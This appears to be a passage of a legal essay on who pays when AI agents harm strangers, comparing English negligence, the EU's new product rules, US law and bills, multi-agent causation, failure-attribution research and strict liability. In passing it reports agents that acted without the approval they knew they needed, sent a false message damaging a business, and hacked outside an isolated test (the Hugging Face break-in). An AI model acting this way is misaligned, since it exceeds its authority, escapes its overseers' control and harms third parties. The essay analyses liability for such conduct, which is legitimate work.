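An agent's written reasoning may provide some evidence. In the Singapore case, the agent wrote that it ought to ask Alice but went ahead anyway, which suggests that a better-worded instruction from her would have made no difference. But IMDA warns that such reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted.

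Experiments may be more reliable. The Taskforce suggests simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. Suppose an expert runs the agent 1,000 times without an approval step and 1,000 times with one, and it makes the wrong reset 30 times without the step and twice with it. The step would have prevented about 28 of every 30 accidents, or 93%, and Tom has to show only that it would probably have prevented his. But English judges are wary of proof by statistics alone, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time of the trial.

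If the landlord or developer should have kept records and didn't, an English court can judge Tom's evidence generously and theirs critically. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had failed to measure the noise that allegedly deafened a seaman. If science can't establish what caused the harm, the Taskforce thinks a court might accept proof that the defendant materially increased the risk. English courts have so far allowed that only for personal injury, mainly in asbestos cases.

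A defendant may still argue that its carelessness did not legally cause the harm because the agent's own decision intervened. The Taskforce compares an AI to a child. Someone who carelessly gives a child the chance to do damage is usually liable even if the child acts deliberately, and the same should be true of someone who carelessly gives an agent that chance.

### Why lost sales usually go uncompensated

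Nadia's claim would probably fail in England, even though her loss was foreseeable and she may be able to prove carelessness and causation. Her loss is purely economic, since the accident did not injure her or damage her property.

*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows how sharp this line is. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It did not recover £1,767 in profit on metal it could have melted while the power was off, although that loss was just as foreseeable and had the same cause.

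Courts make an exception where the defendant took on responsibility to the claimant, for example by giving advice it knew the claimant would rely on. Nadia relied on nothing the landlord or the agent told her. Ruth didn't rely on anything she was told either. She lost orders because her customers believed the lie about her oak.

The traditional reason for the rule is that, without it, careless people could face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", in the words of the American judge Benjamin Cardozo in *Ultramares v Touche* (1931). This concern is real when an alarm closes a street, since every café and taxi driver nearby might claim. California's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2019 when it refused to compensate businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

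A rule designed to prevent unlimited claims is a poor reason to reject Ruth's claim. The false message named only her mill, so she is the only likely claimant, and her loss is limited to the orders she lost. However, a court that let her sue in negligence would sidestep the law on malicious falsehood, which deliberately requires malice.

Other legal systems do not always bar claims for purely economic loss. In 1985, New Jersey's highest court let an airline sue the railway company responsible for a chemical leak that forced the airline to evacuate its terminal, because the railway could foresee who would suffer. Singapore's courts have no separate rule against economic loss. They ask whether the parties were close enough, so the working group could treat the cloud company's lost income as a question of proximity. French law also does not exclude such losses as a class.

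### The EU's new product rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and caused the damage, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counts as a product.

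Article 4 defines "product" to include software. The explanatory recitals mention AI systems and confirm that software counts whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied commercially falls outside the Directive, which could exclude a hobbyist's agent framework. Information is not a product either. Before the new Directive, in the *Krone* case (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product when it mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An agent that changes a boiler's settings does more than supply information, but it is less clear that an agent that sends a false email about wiring does.

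**Who may be sued.** Tom can sue the firm that developed the agent, and the model's developer too if the model was a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If there is neither, he can sue a company that handled storage and delivery. A foreign firm that sells directly over the internet may have none of these. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable if they fail to identify one of the parties above, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked. The landlord is not liable under the Directive merely for using the agent, but he would be if he had substantially modified it outside the manufacturer's control.

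**Who may claim, and for what.** Only human beings have a right to compensation, but they need not have bought or used the product. Article 6 covers three kinds of damage:

1. Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
2. Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes.
3. Destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

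The manufacturer must pay for the financial losses that result from such damage, including the wages Tom loses while he recovers. Whether he gets anything for distress depends on national law. According to the recitals, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves to support a claim.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. One recital says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This addresses the excuse that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, but it doesn't make every mistake a defect, since people may not be entitled to expect perfection.

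**Evidence.** If Tom presents enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. Tom still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that the defect caused any damage of a kind typically consistent with it.

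Another presumption could matter more for AI agents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, Tom only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused his injury. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

**Defences.** A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates that were still under its control, as they usually are with an agent in the cloud. It can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has excluded that defence. Developers will probably struggle to use this argument because it is well known that language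 models make confident mistakes. A court may reduce the award if Tom was at fault, but not because someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover therefore depend on each country's ordinary rules.

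Britain has nothing equivalent. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the Taskforce thinks the Act covers AI only when it is built into a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission plans to review this.

### Is software a product in America?

American courts are divided on whether software counts as a product. In *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend on bail was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot app for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Abungu thinks courts are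 becoming more open to treating AI as a product.

A victim who wins that point may still not get full strict liability. American law is strictest about manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design. For a defective design, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to proving negligence. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help victims, but courts would still need a standard for when data is inadequate, and IMDA reports that there is no definitive number of examples needed to train a model properly.

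A pending bill would settle some of this. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. The section-by-section summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds several points that matter to strangers:

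- If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and may then try to recover the money from the developer.
- Foreign developers must appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits.
- Victims have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.
- The law would cover harm that happened before it passed, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

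The first of these addresses the accountability gap more directly than anything in the EU Directive, which generally doesn't hold deployers liable. The bill also defines harm more broadly, to include financial and reputational injury. In June 2026 BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, still listed the bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, have separately proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. Neither proposal is law, and both face the same January deadline as Warner's AI AGENT Act.

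### One mistake, four losses

For Tom and Nadia, the results depend as much on what they lost as on what anyone did wrong.

| Loss | Negligence in England | EU Directive | US product liability | AI LEAD Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's burn | Yes, if someone was careless | Yes, if the agent was defective | Yes, if the court treats the agent as a product | Yes |
| Tom's photographs | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear |
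| Nadia's lost sales | Usually no | No | Usually no | Possibly |
| Nadia's reputation | Usually no; she would sue for defamation | No | Usually no; she would sue for defamation | Possibly |

The old law and the new differ most over the photographs. An English court might regard erasing a drive as damage to property, but the drive belongs to the landlord, and negligence law generally compensates only someone who owned or possessed the damaged thing. Under the Directive, the loss of personal data is itself a form of damage, so Tom could recover the cost of having a specialist restore the files. If he had a free backup, he would get nothing. If the pictures are permanently lost, any compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law.

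Nadia's right to sue under the AI LEAD Act might depend on whether her shop is a company. According to the summary, the Act gives this right to "an individual", which seems to include a sole trader but perhaps not a company.

The Directive would have done little for the best-known victims of 2026, even if it had been in force where they were. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have claimed. Scott Shambaugh had his reputation attacked, and the Philadelphia police received a false tip. The new rules will help people like Tom when agents control boilers, cars and family files, but so far agents have mostly harmed strangers by sending messages and entering computer systems.

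## How is liability divided among several firms and agents?

The agent that scalded Tom worked alone, but many tasks now pass between agents from different firms. Suppose a farm's agent plans to spray a field with weedkiller. It asks a mapping firm's agent where the field ends, and the answer wrongly includes a strip of the orchard next door. A drone company's agent then sprays the strip and kills £100,000 worth of young apple trees belonging to Hana, who has no contract with any of the three firms.

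Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that agents further down a chain may treat an earlier error as fact and act on it irreversibly before any person has reviewed the whole chain. Afterwards each firm can blame another. The farm can point out that it meant to spray only its own land, the mapping firm that it sprayed nothing, and the drone company that it followed the map.

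Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would hold whoever receives information responsible for relying on it, because the receiver is free to reject it. That is a good reason to make the drone company check its cameras, but it does little to excuse a firm that sells maps so that its customers don't have to survey the land.

More than one firm can be liable for the same harm. The farm may have been careless in letting its agent order spraying beside an orchard without a person's approval. The mapping firm may have been careless in selling boundary data it had not tested, and the drone company may have been careless in ignoring its cameras. If Hana proves all this, and that each failure helped cause the damage, all three firms are liable to her.

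### When every defendant can say it would have happened anyway

The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. It works in Hana's case because a correct map, a sensible person at the farm or a look at the camera would have saved the trees.

The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose the drone company's agent had consulted two firms' maps, both with the same mistake, and would have relied on either. The trees would still have died if only one firm had made the mistake, so the test would excuse both. The American Restatement of Torts avoids this by treating each firm as a cause if its conduct would have been enough by itself.

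Causation is harder to prove when no contribution would have been enough by itself. English law then sometimes accepts proof that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. In the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example, which Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise, two waste plants, one staffed only by people and the other using an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold.

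Suppose fish die at 10 units of waste. If two plants release 5 units each, stopping either one saves the fish, so both count as causes under the usual test. If three plants release 5 units each, stopping any one leaves 10 units and the fish still die, so none counts as a cause under that test. No single plant's waste was necessary or sufficient to kill the fish. The same could happen if three firms' booking agents flooded a hospital's appointment system and any two of them would have crashed it.

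According to Mishcon de Reya, courts have mostly used this principle for industrial disease and clinical negligence, but the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" not to apply it to AI. Mandagere points out that it applies only when there are several wrongdoers. If only one of the three booking firms had been careless, a patient harmed by the crash could not use the principle, because the other two agents would have crashed the system anyway.

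Sometimes the victim knows that one of two careless defendants caused the harm but not which. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The same rule could help a victim who lost her evidence when an agent's logs disappeared, but only if both firms had been careless towards her.

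### Who bears an insolvent firm's share?

Suppose a court puts 50% of the responsibility for Hana's loss on the mapping firm, 30% on the drone company and 20% on the farm. The mapping firm is insolvent and has no insurance.

English law makes careless parties jointly and severally liable when they cause the same indivisible harm. Hana could therefore collect the full £100,000 from the drone company, which could then claim a contribution from the farm under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court would divide the loss as it found "just and equitable", and would probably split the mapping firm's share between the two solvent firms in the ratio 30 to 20.

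Many American states have replaced this rule with proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. Hana would then lose £50,000. Texas makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it is more than 50% responsible, so Hana would do no better there. California uses proportionate shares for pain and suffering but keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, so her trees would be covered in full.

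| Rule, for a loss of 100,000 | Mapping firm pays | Drone company pays | Farm pays | Victim receives | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, all solvent | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Joint and several, mapping firm insolvent | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Proportionate, mapping firm insolvent | 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| California, mapping firm insolvent, 40,000 of the loss for pain and suffering | 0 | 48,000 | 32,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

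The objection to joint and several liability is that the farm pays twice its share, and would pay everything if the drone company failed too. Victims also have a reason to sue the richest firm, even if it was only slightly at fault. But somebody has to bear the missing £50,000, and Hana did nothing wrong. The farm and the drone company chose whom to work with and could have asked whether the mapping firm had insurance. This argument is weaker against a firm that trained a general-purpose model and had no say in who used it.

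No defendant pays for damage it had no part in. If the drone had also strayed into another orchard because of its own faulty navigation, the mapping firm would owe nothing for those trees. A court can also reduce the award if the victim was partly to blame. Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it is hazardous. This will rarely affect strangers like Hana, because they were not using the AI and had no output to check.

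### Acting together

American law can also hold someone liable for a wrong that another person carried out. Yao takes section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts as a starting point for thinking about people who work with AI agents. Under that section, a defendant is liable for harm another person causes if the defendant:

1. acts with that person in committing a wrong, or under a common design to commit one,
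2. knows that the other person is breaching a duty and gives substantial help or encouragement, or
3. gives substantial help towards a wrongful result while also breaching the defendant's own duty to the victim.

In *Bierczynski v Rogers* (1968), two drivers raced on a public road in Delaware and one of them hit another car. The court held both racers liable, even though only one was in the collision.

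The section would add little to Hana's claim. The firms agreed to spray a field, which is lawful, and none of them knew that the drone was heading for her trees. The third route might apply to the mapping firm, but only if the firm breached its own duty, and that breach would usually make it liable in negligence anyway.

Section 876 would matter more if two firms' agents planned together to spread lies about Ruth's oak. If the owners knew, the case would be much like the road race. If they didn't, a court would have to treat the agents' plan as the owners' own, and section 876 doesn't require that. Firms that supply the same model to everyone have a further defence. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court drew on similar common-law rules when it refused to hold social media companies liable for helping a terrorist attack merely because terrorists used their services.

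### Finding the agent at fault

To get a contribution from the farm, the drone company may have to show whose agent went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could work this out from logs. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents cooperated to answer questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent responsible and the step where it made its "decisive error".

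The researchers' definition of a decisive error resembles the usual legal test. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if several errors qualify, the earliest counts. The researchers had models look for this error in the whole log at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly halving the section to search. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

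*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) improves on those figures. In its method, one AI agent turns the log into a map of which steps influenced which, and another traces the failure backwards through the map. The method named the right agent in 71.2% of cases and the right step in 55.2% on systems assembled by an algorithm, and in 63.8% and 29.3% on a more complex system built by hand. Much of the improvement seems to come from better models, since the same model scored 67.2% and 46.4% when reading the raw logs of the algorithm-built systems.

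More complete logs help too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failures along with the instructions and messages each agent had received. With all this information, their standard method correctly identified the agent at fault in about 66% of cases and the faulty step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Hana would start with even less information, because each firm holds its own agent's records.

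Which agent is at fault also depends on how the cause of a failure is defined. Zhang and colleagues would look for the earliest decisive error, which in Hana's case is probably the wrong boundary. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed, so they might name the drone company's agent instead. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 logs disagreed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. It argues that several answers can be valid at once. Expert witnesses for rival firms could therefore disagree even if both are honest and competent.

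Some high scores also mean less than they seem to. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on its data. Most of those failures were customer-service agents giving up, and they were labeled as failing at the point where they gave up. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. Agents usually harm strangers by doing something rather than by giving up, so the result on those 66 is the better guide.

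Researchers can avoid arguments over labels by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers inserted one mistake into a successful run and kept the cases that then failed. The cause is therefore known, but these cases are simpler than Hana's, where three firms may have been careless. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model for the task. On this collection, it beat a much larger model by 4.4 percentage points at naming the agent at fault, so an expert witness might not need the most expensive model.

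### Would this evidence persuade a court?

A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that something is more likely than not, and a method that identifies the agent at fault 71% of the time isn't enough to do that, even though 71% is more than half. The figure is an average over test failures in which one system kept the whole log, and it may not carry over to a dispute between three firms with separate records. The method also doesn't show whether the agent's firm was careless, since an agent can make the decisive mistake even when its firm has taken every reasonable precaution.

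American federal judges consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, so results from a method that names the wrong step in 70% of failures on a hand-built system would be hard to get admitted. Such a method would be more useful for deciding where to look. On the algorithm-built systems, Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the right one 84% of the time, which could greatly reduce how much a lawyer has to read.

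Rerunning the agents would give better evidence than reading their logs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished log cannot tell a cause from a coincidence. They propose restoring the system to a moment before the failure, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the system run on from there. In Hana's case, an expert would correct the boundary and see whether the drone's agent still sprayed the orchard.

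But a rerun can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored apparently identical copies of 24 saved states. The copies of each state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run for 9 states in one test and 20 in another. The saved files did not include the system's position in a sequence of random numbers, and restoring it fixed the problem. Two experts' reruns can therefore match each other and still fail to reproduce what happened. The test doesn't show how often such an error would change a verdict, because the final scores never changed and it used a fixed script instead of a language model.

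Courts can sometimes do without this evidence. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. A drone that sprays the wrong orchard might justify a similar inference against the drone company, though the inference would be less useful for establishing who drew the map.

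The choice of liability rule also determines who bears the risk of weak evidence. Under joint and several liability, Hana must prove that each firm she sues was careless and contributed to the damage, but the firms have to argue about percentages among themselves. Under proportionate liability, she has to dispute the percentages too, because they determine how much she recovers. The solvent firms have a strong incentive to shift blame onto the insolvent mapping firm, and each percentage point they shift costs her £1,000.

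### Systems that nobody can untangle

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, analyse such disputes mainly under American law. They say courts could divide the harm among the agents' providers according to what each contributed, but that these contributions are hard to estimate. They predict that courts will fall back on joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes, which also avoids a dispute between expert witnesses. That prediction is too confident for states that have abolished the rule.

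Gabison and Xian argue that if only the firm behind the coordinating agent had to pay, the firms behind the other agents would have little reason to improve them. A principal may be liable for choosing the original agent carelessly. If that agent then recruits others, Gabison and Xian think the principal's failure is more likely to count as poor supervision.

Some suggest that if groups of agents harm outsiders too often, courts might treat using them as a risky activity and impose strict liability. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful.

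A hypothetical case shows why being part of a chain isn't enough to make someone liable. Peter hires a company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. Its agents book an airline service and a drone firm, and the drone malfunctions and drops the cake on a woman, who sues all four. Peter only ordered a delivery, and the airline service flew the cake safely to Utah. Unless they were careless, joint and several liability would not make either of them pay. Whether the delivery company is liable depends on how it chose and supervised the drone firm, and on whether the law treats that firm as its contractor.

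Gabison and Xian limited their analysis to systems of up to a few dozen agents because they did not expect larger ones to become practical soon. The Hugging Face attack involved far more agents, but OpenAI ran them all, so nobody had to divide the blame among several owners. Dividing it would be much harder if a group of that size had hundreds of owners.

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose a separate rule for each of three situations. When software works as an assistant, the person or firm it acts for would be vicariously liable for its wrongful decisions, as they would be for a human assistant's. When people and machines work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the group would count as the actor, and the enterprise behind it would pay. When many interconnected machines cause harm and nobody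 can identify a responsible actor, a collective fund would pay.

This scheme would help victims whom present law leaves out, because they wouldn't have to prove that a particular person was careless. But deciding which rule applies would be difficult. Hana could say that the drone company's software was the company's assistant, while the company could say that a crowd of machines caused the damage, so the fund should pay. The parties might then argue about what kind of group the agents formed instead of who was at fault.

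### What contracts can and cannot change

Firms can settle many of these questions in advance by contract. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to be the most important source of rules on liability between businesses in most AI supply chains. A supplier can cap what it owes its customer, or one firm can promise to cover another's losses, which is called an indemnity.

Suppose the farm had promised to indemnify the drone company for any claim arising from the job. Hana could still collect £100,000 from the drone company, but the farm would have to reimburse the full amount, which is five times its share of the blame. If the mapping firm were solvent but its terms capped its liability at the £500 it charged, the other firms might be unable to recover its £50,000 share. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that contracts can restrict or prevent contribution claims.

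None of this reduces what Hana can claim, because she, like Tom, never agreed to it. Similarly, under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer may agree not to recover its losses from a small firm that supplied defective software, but the injured person can still sue that firm.

Contracts can still affect Hana indirectly. An indemnity depends on the solvency of the firm that gave it, so if the farm goes bankrupt, the drone company has to bear the loss. An agent that chooses suppliers during a task may also accept a liability cap that nobody at the farm has read. If the mapping firm had bought insurance before it failed, English law would let her claim directly from the insurer, subject to the policy's limits and exclusions.

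## Should someone pay when nobody was at fault?

Suppose the farm, the mapping firm and the drone company had all taken reasonable care, and the drone had killed Hana's apple trees anyway. None of them would owe her anything in negligence, so she would bear the £100,000 loss herself. Strict liability would make at least one of them pay. The law already imposes it on people who keep tigers or blast rock with dynamite. The EU also imposes it on makers of defective products, and will soon include software makers. Whether it should cover AI agents more widely depends on how closely they resemble these older dangers, and on how firms would respond.

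### Dangerous things that escape

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner had contractors build a reservoir. Water broke through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner himself had not been careless, but the English courts made him pay. They held that anyone who keeps something on his land that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must answer for the damage if it does. The House of Lords limited the rule to unusual uses of land.

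Deven Desai, who with Riedl proposed borrowing from agency law, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that lawyers could use strict liability when a company loses control of AI software that was meant to stay in an isolated test environment. He thinks the industry's own warnings, including the many pages about risk in Anthropic's share-offering documents, would strengthen such a case.

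The judges' words describe OpenAI's agents well, because OpenAI kept them for its own purposes, knew they could hack, and failed to keep them in. But English courts now read the rule narrowly. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated it as protecting people with rights in land against exceptionally dangerous uses of neighbouring land, and ruled out claims for personal injury. Copying files from a cloud server does not damage anyone's land. Maria's agent also never escaped, because she sent it to the timber market herself.

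### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts developed *Rylands* into a broader rule. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

Desai thinks AI programs probably qualify. He sees common usage as an obstacle, but thinks lawyers could overcome it for "rogue AI" that most people cannot obtain. A lot depends on how a court describes the activity, because many people use AI agents to shop, while very few companies run unreleased models with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks.

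The first condition is harder to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could likewise argue that a better-isolated test would have contained its agents. That argument might defeat a strict liability claim, but it could weaken OpenAI's defence against a negligence claim. The harm must also be physical, and Hugging Face mainly suffered data theft and cleanup costs.

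### Wild and domestic animals

An animal, unlike a reservoir, chooses where to go. Like an AI agent, it has no money and cannot be sued, so any claim has to be made against its keeper. The keeper of a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was strong. For a dog or a horse, the traditional American rule imposes strict liability only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the particular animal was unusually dangerous for its kind. Many states have stricter statutes on dog bites.

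England's Animals Act 1971 can also cover behaviour that is normal for the species in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened several horses out of their field at night, and one collided with a car. The keepers had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable because they knew horses bolt when they panic.

On this comparison, OpenAI's research model was something like a tiger. Maria's purchasing agent is more like a dog, since it is common, useful and usually harmless. All language models sometimes invent facts, so the traditional American rule would probably excuse her. The English rule might hold her liable if she knew that models tend to invent facts in certain circumstances.

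The comparison with animals is less helpful in deciding who should pay. A bite shows that one dog is dangerous, but when one copy of a model does something harmful, every other copy may have the same tendency. The developer is the most likely to hear about the harm and can often change all the copies at once, which no breeder can do with dogs it has sold. Animal law would still usually make the deployer liable, because the deployer keeps the agent. The American animal rules also cover only physical harm, so a legislature would have to write a new rule to compensate Ruth for her lost orders.

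### How strict liability affects a deployer's decisions

In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell set out the main economic argument for strict liability. Negligence law gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give careful people a reason to consider whether to do the activity at all.

Suppose an agent is worth £12,000 a year to its deployer. Without precautions, it has a 20% chance each year of doing £150,000 of harm to strangers, so the expected harm is £30,000 a year. Precautions cost £2,000 and reduce the chance to 10%, which lowers the expected harm to £15,000.

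Under negligence law, a deployer that can pay for any harm will take the precautions, because a careful deployer owes nothing and keeps 12 − 2 = 10, while a careless one expects to lose 18. But the agent still shouldn't be running, because strangers bear the remaining 15 in harm, which leaves everyone taken together worse off by 5. Under strict liability, the deployer bears that 15 itself. It expects 12 − 2 − 15 = −5, so it leaves the agent switched off. An agent worth 20 would still be worth running, because its deployer would expect to gain 3 after paying for the precautions and the harm.

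Now suppose victims can collect at most 3 from the deployer. It pays 3 whether the harm is 4 or 150, so a 10% chance of an accident costs it only 0.3 on average.

| Deployer's expected gain | Can pay 150 | Can pay only 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with precautions | 10 | 10 |
| Negligence, without precautions | −18 | 11.4 |
| Strict liability, with precautions | −5 | 9.7 |
| Strict liability, without precautions | −18 | 11.4 |
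| Agent switched off | 0 | 0 |

Strict liability no longer deters the deployer from running the agent, and neither rule makes precautions worthwhile. The deployer's best choice is to run the agent carelessly and go bankrupt if something goes wrong.

Strict liability can even be the worse rule for a deployer with slightly more money. If victims could collect 15, a deployer under negligence law would expect to net 10 with precautions and 9 without, so it would take them. Under strict liability it would expect to net 8.5 with precautions and 9 without, so it would skip them. Precautions remove liability entirely under negligence law, but under strict liability they only make the deployer less likely to have to pay.

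### Gabriel Weil's proposals

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two weaknesses in American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. He would apply strict liability and make punitive damages more widely available.

His case for punitive damages concerns disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the developer and its insurers could pay only $10 billion. The unpaid $90 billion is an expected cost of $90 million that the developer has no financial reason to consider. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $1 million accident. If a court would add $900 million in punitive damages after the small accident, the developer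 would face the missing $90 million as an expected cost (1/10 × $900 million) before any disaster happened.

This is a clever answer to the problem of the deployer with only 3, because it collects the money while there is still somebody to collect it from. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a small error in that estimate would change the award by hundreds of millions. The award might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful, and the award in this example is 900 times. The Court left room for exceptions, but it would be unlikely to allow one against a company that had not even been careless.

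### The CLAIM Act

A proposal in Congress would deal with the first of Weil's two weaknesses. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, Semafor, 2026) says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A discussion draft has no legal force, and legislators often change such drafts before introducing them as bills.

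The AI Agent Accountability Act proposed by Senators Hawley and Murphy is closer to a negligence rule. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the two sides would spend much of the trial arguing about what limits were reasonable, an argument Trahan's approach would avoid.

How much a strict rule for developers would help Ruth depends on whether it covers purely financial loss and whether "developer" means the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the purchasing agent, or both. Making developers liable has the advantage that they usually have more money than someone like Maria, but it gives Maria no new reason to restrict what her agent posts.

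### Objections and replies

Critics of strict liability worry that it would stop people from building or using good software. Hyperdimensional argues that software has driven American growth for at least two decades, partly because its developers have been hard to sue, and that tort liability could bring this to a "dramatic halt". In the numerical example, stopping the agent was the right result because it did more harm than good, but the example assumed that the deployer received the whole benefit. If the agent was worth 12 to its deployer and another 8 to the public, for instance because it fixed free software that everyone uses, it would be worth running, but strict liability would still make its deployer switch it off. That is a good reason to subsidise useful agents, but a weaker reason to let them injure people without compensation, because the injured people would then pay for the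 subsidy.

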